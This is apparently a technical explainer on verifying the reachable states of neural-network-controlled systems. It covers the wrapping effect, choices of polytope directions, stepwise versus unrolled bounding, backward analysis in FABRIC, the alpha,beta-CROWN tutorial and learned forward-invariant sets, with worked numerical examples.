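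If each step also shrinks all distances to 0.8 of their previous length, the machine is stable, and the true set has an area of about 0.05 after ten steps. Boxing still doubles the area at each step while the shrinking multiplies it by 0.64, so the enclosure's area grows by 28% per step and reaches 47 after ten steps. All the offsets are exact, so a better verifier would not make the enclosure smaller.

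Better directions would tighten the enclosure. The octagonal list contains the normals of both the upright and the tilted square, so it encloses every step of the 45-degree rotation exactly. For other angles, if the starting set is a regular polygon whose facet normals are the listed directions, the enclosure is loosest when each step turns the polygon by half the angle between neighbouring directions.

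| Evenly spaced directions | Growth in width per step | Width after 20 steps, relative to the true set |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41.4% | 1,024 |
| 8 | 8.2% | 4.9 |
| 16 | 2.0% | 1.5 |
| 32 | 0.5% | 1.1 |

A small mismatch that hardly matters for a single output set can therefore ruin a long analysis.

*Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) recommends another remedy, splitting the starting set. In the rotation without shrinking, the box extends 31 units too far on each side after ten steps. Cutting the square into 31 by 31 pieces reduces this to 1 unit, but each piece's box still widens by 41% per step, so splitting once at the start only delays the problem.

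### Stepwise and unrolled analysis

An engineer can also avoid the intermediate enclosures by joining copies of the one-step system into one large network, as Entesari and Fazlyab do, and bounding that network's outputs for inputs in the initial set. Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab compared this unrolled analysis with the stepwise one in *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems* (2022).

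The small network becomes a feedback system if we use its two outputs as its next two inputs. After one step, the states fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The first output of the second step is y₁ + y₂, which is at most 2 on the triangle. If we first enclose the triangle in a box, the bound rises to 4, even with a complete verifier, because the box contains (2, 2). Unrolling both steps gives a bound of 3 with the linear relaxation and 2 with a complete verifier. Analyzing one step at a time also gives 2 if the intermediate polytope includes the direction (1, 1) with its exact offset.

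Chen and colleagues prove that, for a class of verifiers they call separable, unrolling gives bounds at least as tight as those from stepwise analysis. A separable verifier describes each layer by its own constraints and finds the largest value of c·x that they allow. Mixed-integer programming, linear programming and backward bound propagation are all separable. Stepwise analysis cuts the chain of layers at an intermediate state and lets that state be any point in the enclosing polytope. Every solution of the unrolled constraints has an intermediate state that satisfies all the facet inequalities, so it is also a solution of the stepwise problem. The stepwise maximum is therefore at least as large as the unrolled one.

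Enclosing the states in a new polytope at each step can loosen the bounds, even for a linear system. If the next state is Ax, then c·Ax = (Aᵀc)·x, so a tight bound along c at one step needs a tight bound along Aᵀc at the step before, and the fixed directions may not include Aᵀc. Backward bound propagation on the unrolled network carries c back through all the steps, so it computes the right intermediate directions itself.

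The theorem does not cover forward bound propagation, which carries linear bounds from the inputs towards the outputs. Chen and colleagues trained a ReLU network to imitate a two-dimensional oscillator and found that, with forward propagation, bounding two unrolled steps together gave looser boxes than bounding them one at a time. When it is unclear which method is tighter, an engineer can run both and keep the smaller offset in each direction.

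#### What each procedure costs

For a system with four state variables, 50 steps and the eight axis directions, stepwise analysis computes 400 bounds, each on one copy of the system. Unrolling also computes 400 bounds if we want a box at every step, but on networks that grow from one copy at the first step to 50 at the last. Unrolling therefore takes about 25 times as long with a verifier whose running time is proportional to the network's size. The slowdown can be far greater with a complete verifier, because the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of undecided neurons, and unrolling all 50 steps turns a controller with 500 hidden neurons into a network with 25,000.

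If an unknown disturbance can act at each step, the unrolled network has a separate input for each step's disturbance. With one disturbance variable, the four original inputs become 54 after 50 steps, which makes splitting the input set impractical.

If the only requirement is one linear inequality at the last step, unrolling needs a single query, along the direction of that inequality. Stepwise analysis still needs a bounded polytope at each of the 49 earlier steps, with facet directions that preserve whatever later steps depend on.

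A compromise is to unroll a few steps at a time. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) describes a version that unrolls s steps, encloses the result in a box, and starts again from that box. For the 45-degree rotation, unrolling two steps at a time removes the wrapping effect entirely, because two steps make a quarter turn, which maps the square onto itself.

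### Enclosing nonlinear dynamics

In most real systems, the machine is nonlinear, like the neural network that controls it. For example, each coordinate of a car's position changes at a rate equal to the car's speed times the cosine or sine of its heading. In *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025), Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues bound such functions with straight lines and combine these bounds with the controller.

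This method breaks a function into one-variable parts joined by arithmetic operations. Where a part curves upwards, a line segment joining two points on the curve lies above it and a tangent lies below it. Where it curves downwards, the reverse is true. The method combines these bounds into a union of small polyhedra that contains the graph of the whole function, then encodes the polyhedra and the ReLU controller as mixed-integer constraints. Maximising c·x over the next state x under these constraints gives a valid offset for any direction c.

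The enclosure of the dynamics loosens as the set of states grows. If the car's heading lies between 2.1 and 2.11 radians, a single line above the cosine exceeds it by at most about 0.000006. Over an interval ten times as wide, the maximum gap is about 100 times larger. Wrapping therefore adds error to a nonlinear system in two ways, because the oversized set is the starting set for the next step and also loosens the bounds on the dynamics. Using more line segments tightens these bounds but enlarges the mixed-integer program.

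The running example is a car with four state variables: two coordinates, the steering angle and the speed. The controller has one hidden layer of 500 neurons, and the car must reach a goal box within 50 steps of 0.2 time units. The second coordinate starts in an interval of width 0.05, and the goal box has width 0.4 in that coordinate. For the last enclosure to fit inside the goal, the interval can widen at most eightfold, or by about 4.2% per step on average over 50 steps. Growth of 41% per step, as in the boxed rotation, would reach the eightfold limit in six steps.

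Akinwande and colleagues report better results on their benchmarks than OVERTVerify, an earlier mixed-integer method, and CORA, which passes sets through the system one step at a time. They compare complete tools, so the results don't show how much the facet directions contribute.

### Working forwards and backwards

Forward analysis starts from the initial states, while backward analysis starts from a target and finds the states that lead to it. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, March 2026) combines the two so that neither has to cover all the steps.

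One way to prove that a system avoids an unsafe set is to enclose both the states it can reach in the first F steps and the states from which it could enter the unsafe set within the remaining B steps. The system is safe if no forward enclosure intersects the unsafe set and the last forward enclosure intersects no backward enclosure.

The rotation shows why this can help. Suppose the initial and unsafe sets are both upright squares with sides of length 2, and we want to know whether the system is in the unsafe square after 12 steps. Forward boxes grow to a half-width of 64, so they prove safety only if the centres of the two squares are more than 65 apart along some axis. With six steps forward from the initial set and six backward from the unsafe set, both boxes have a half-width of 8, so a distance of more than 16 along some axis is enough.

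FABRIC encloses the backward sets in boxes. For each state variable, a mixed-integer program finds the smallest and largest values among the states whose successor could lie in the target. The first box is often loose because the enclosure of the dynamics must cover the whole operating range, so the method repeats the calculation with that box as the new range.

For example, suppose that a state x between 0 and 8 moves to x²/4, and that states of 4 or more are unsafe. The next state is unsafe exactly when x ≥ 4. Replacing x² with a straight line that bounds it from above between 0 and 8 gives the looser condition x ≥ 2. Repeating the calculation on the range from 2 to 8 gives x ≥ 3.2, and two more rounds give 3.71 and 3.90. Akinwande and colleagues stop after ten rounds or when a round improves the volume by less than 1%.

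Proving that a system reaches a goal requires an inner approximation of the backward set, containing only states that are certain to reach the goal. FABRIC guesses a box, for example by shrinking the outer box or by using sampled states, and keeps it only if a forward enclosure proves that all successors of its states land in the target.

Backward steps take more computation than forward ones, so at least three quarters of the steps are forward. The actuated cart uses 15 forward and 5 backward steps. The car uses 47 and 3, with the forward steps divided into four blocks. Within a block, the method first computes boxes step by step, then uses them as limits when it solves several steps together. Engineers can combine stepwise and unrolled analysis in this way with any verifier.

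The third test system is an aircraft attitude model with six state variables. For each system, the team trained controllers with half, one and two times as many neurons as the standard benchmark controller. They report significant improvements over earlier backward methods and over forward analysis alone. On the attitude model, the earlier backward tools had to use a simpler approximation of the dynamics to avoid timing out, so any difference in tightness there is partly due to that approximation.

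### The α,β-CROWN control tutorial

The May 2026 tutorial by Li and colleagues covers similar tasks with a general-purpose verifier. The verifier bounds the next state over a box of current states, and repeating this gives a box for every step. These boxes are subject to the wrapping effect.

The first example has one state variable and a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons. An interval is the only convex shape available in one dimension, so there are no facet directions to choose. A second example bounds a system with two state variables and shows how to limit the computation. The verifier tightens the bounds for up to 360 seconds by default, but the example stops it after 30 seconds or 100 rounds. With one round, the verifier returns the plain CROWN bound. These are programming examples, and the tutorial doesn't measure how tight the resulting sets are.

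Its only timing result is for a two-dimensional quadrotor, where a model trained with the verifier's bounds in the loss function was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. How a controller is trained can thus affect verification time as much as the choice of verification method does.

Most of the tutorial is about proving properties for all future time. To prove stability, it uses a Lyapunov function V, an energy-like quantity that decreases at every step. The system never leaves the set of states where V(x) is below some level ρ. This set usually has curved sides, but α,β-CROWN only accepts boxes of inputs. Li and colleagues therefore check that every state in a surrounding box either has V(x) of at least ρ or moves to a state that is still in the box and has a lower V.

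### Proving that a system never leaves a set

In October 2026, Song and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to find forward-invariant sets without a Lyapunov function. A set is forward-invariant if, from every state in it, the next state is also in the set, so a proof about one step covers all later steps and no error accumulates.

For a candidate polytope P with facets cᵢ·x ≤ dᵢ and a one-step map g, the condition is

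cᵢ·g(x) ≤ dᵢ for every x in P and every i.

The facet directions and offsets are both fixed before the verifier runs, because P is both the input set and the set that must contain the outputs. For each facet, the verifier only has to check whether cᵢ·g(x) ≤ dᵢ for every x in P. It can stop as soon as its upper bound on cᵢ·g(x) drops to dᵢ, and it doesn't need bisection. A box in six dimensions takes 12 of these inequalities.

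If the exact offset of the next states along cᵢ exceeds dᵢ, the candidate is not invariant, and the difference shows how far the states overshoot. If the invariance check succeeds, the polytope with the tightened offsets is also invariant. It lies inside P and contains g(P), so its next states land in it.

The choice of directions still affects whether a polytope is invariant. Under the rotation that scales distances by 0.8, the square with half-width 1 is not invariant, because its corners move to points on the axes 1.13 from the centre. The regular octagon around the same unit circle is invariant, because each step maps it to a copy of itself scaled by 0.8. A verifier that accepts only boxes can check the octagon with the tutorial's technique, which is to prove that every state in the surrounding square either lies outside the octagon or has a successor inside it.

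Song and colleagues still use a box, but in new coordinates. They train an invertible neural network T that maps states to a new space, where the candidate is always the cube with half-width 1. The training penalises points of this cube that leave a slightly smaller cube, of half-width 0.995, within three steps. These points come from the interior and boundary of the larger cube, a search for the worst violations, and earlier difficult cases. Training on sampled points does not prove anything by itself, but the smaller cube leaves the verifier some margin.

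α,β-CROWN then checks whether the system, rewritten in the new coordinates, maps the cube into itself. If it returns "true", the corresponding set in the original space is invariant. The flat facets of the cube become curved surfaces there, so T plays the role of the directions in an ordinary template. An untrained or badly trained T can make the proof fail but can't make it wrong.

The team tested 45 controllers and found a proven set for each.

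| System | State variables | Neurons per controller | Sets proved | Volume requested | Median volume found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 128 | 20 of 20 | 1.8 | 1.307 |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | 128 | 20 of 20 | 0.896 | 0.346 |
| Planar aircraft | 6 | 24 | 5 of 5 | 51.2 | 0.012 |

Domain experts chose the boxes that define the requested volumes. For the aircraft, the proven sets cover about 0.02% of the requested volume, so the guarantee applies to few starting states. Yet along each axis, the sets extend over roughly 18% to 120% of the requested range. A box with their average extents has a volume of about 4, and the sets fill roughly 0.3% of it. They are evidently thin and slanted or curved, so axis-aligned facets in the original space would describe them very poorly.

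The comparison method found no set for any controller. It normally adjusts the controller and the set together, but Song and colleagues had to freeze the controller to match their own task, so its failure is weak evidence of how their approach would compare with a method designed for fixed controllers. They mention one such method, which can check a given slanted box but doesn't search for another if the check fails. For systems whose dynamics are themselves a neural network, *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (2025) propagates boxes of states and control inputs through the layers.

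### Larger systems and real machines

The systems in these case studies have between one and six state variables. Song and colleagues argue that their systems, which have two to six, are representative because the classic control problems in Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated systems, have the same range. That makes the results comparable with other research but doesn't show that the methods work for a robot with 20 joints, which has 40 state variables, a position and a speed for each joint. Going from six variables to 40 increases the number of axis directions only from 12 to 80. But halving the range of every variable makes 64 pieces with six variables and about a trillion with 40.

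The guarantees also hold only for the equations given to the verifier. Song and colleagues prove invariance for a model that moves in discrete steps. A machine that moves continuously can leave the set between steps, so they show that one must widen the set by a bound on this deviation before comparing it with the unsafe states. They suggest dropping this correction when the steps are short enough, which is reasonable in practice but leaves the continuous machine's safety unproven.

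Friction, wear and wind can also make the machine behave differently from the model. If the real next state may lie up to ε from the predicted one, a facet with a direction of length 1 needs cᵢ·g(x) ≤ dᵢ - ε. The octagon in the shrinking rotation has exact next-step offsets of 0.8 and facets at 1, so it stays invariant for any ε up to 0.2. A "true" result for the original facets doesn't include this margin, but the verifier can check the stricter condition in the same way. The value of ε has to come from measurements of the machine.
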